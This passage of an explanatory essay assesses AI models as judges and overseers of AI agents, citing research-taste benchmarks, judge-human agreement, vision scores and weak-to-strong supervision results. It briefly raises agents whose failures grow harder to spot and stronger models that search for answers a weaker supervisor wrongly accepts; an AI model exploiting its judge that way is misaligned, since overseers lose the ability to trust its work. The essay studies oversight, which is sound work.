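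A low score on *TASTE* doesn't prove that a model's judgment is bad, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

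The two benchmarks test different skills, and Opus 5.5 was not included in the *TASTE* study. But together they suggest that models may become better than experts at research with measurable results while remaining poor judges of research without such results, which would be a problem for oversight.

### The case for optimism

An imperfect judge can still improve on human review. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people on short text answers about as often as people agreed with each other. In the Image Reconstruction Game, GPT-5.2's likeness scores tracked human scores about as well as another person's would have. If the realistic alternative is a tired reviewer, matching human agreement across every step of every run would already be a large gain. This argument is strong for tasks that people can check but don't have time to, though it doesn't apply to tasks they reliably misjudge.

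Models are also improving quickly in areas that limit them as judges, such as vision. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra, whose system card appeared in September 2026, had a 73.9% chance of getting a whole family of questions right on every try. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2% by November. Claude Fable rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2. Better vision should help a judge notice an extra finger or a cheaper car in a list of results. But agents use the same models, so their failures may become harder to spot too.

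A judge may not need to be as capable as the agent at everything, because checking that an order went through is easier than finding the product and buying it. There is also some evidence that a weaker model can help train a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters specialised in the task. The larger models started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, their small supervisors scored 79.2%, and the larger models reached 82.5% after training. They gained most when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's, which is another reason to choose judges whose errors are unlike those of the model they train. But these models learned from a fixed set of labels, so they could not search for answers that the supervisor would wrongly accept.
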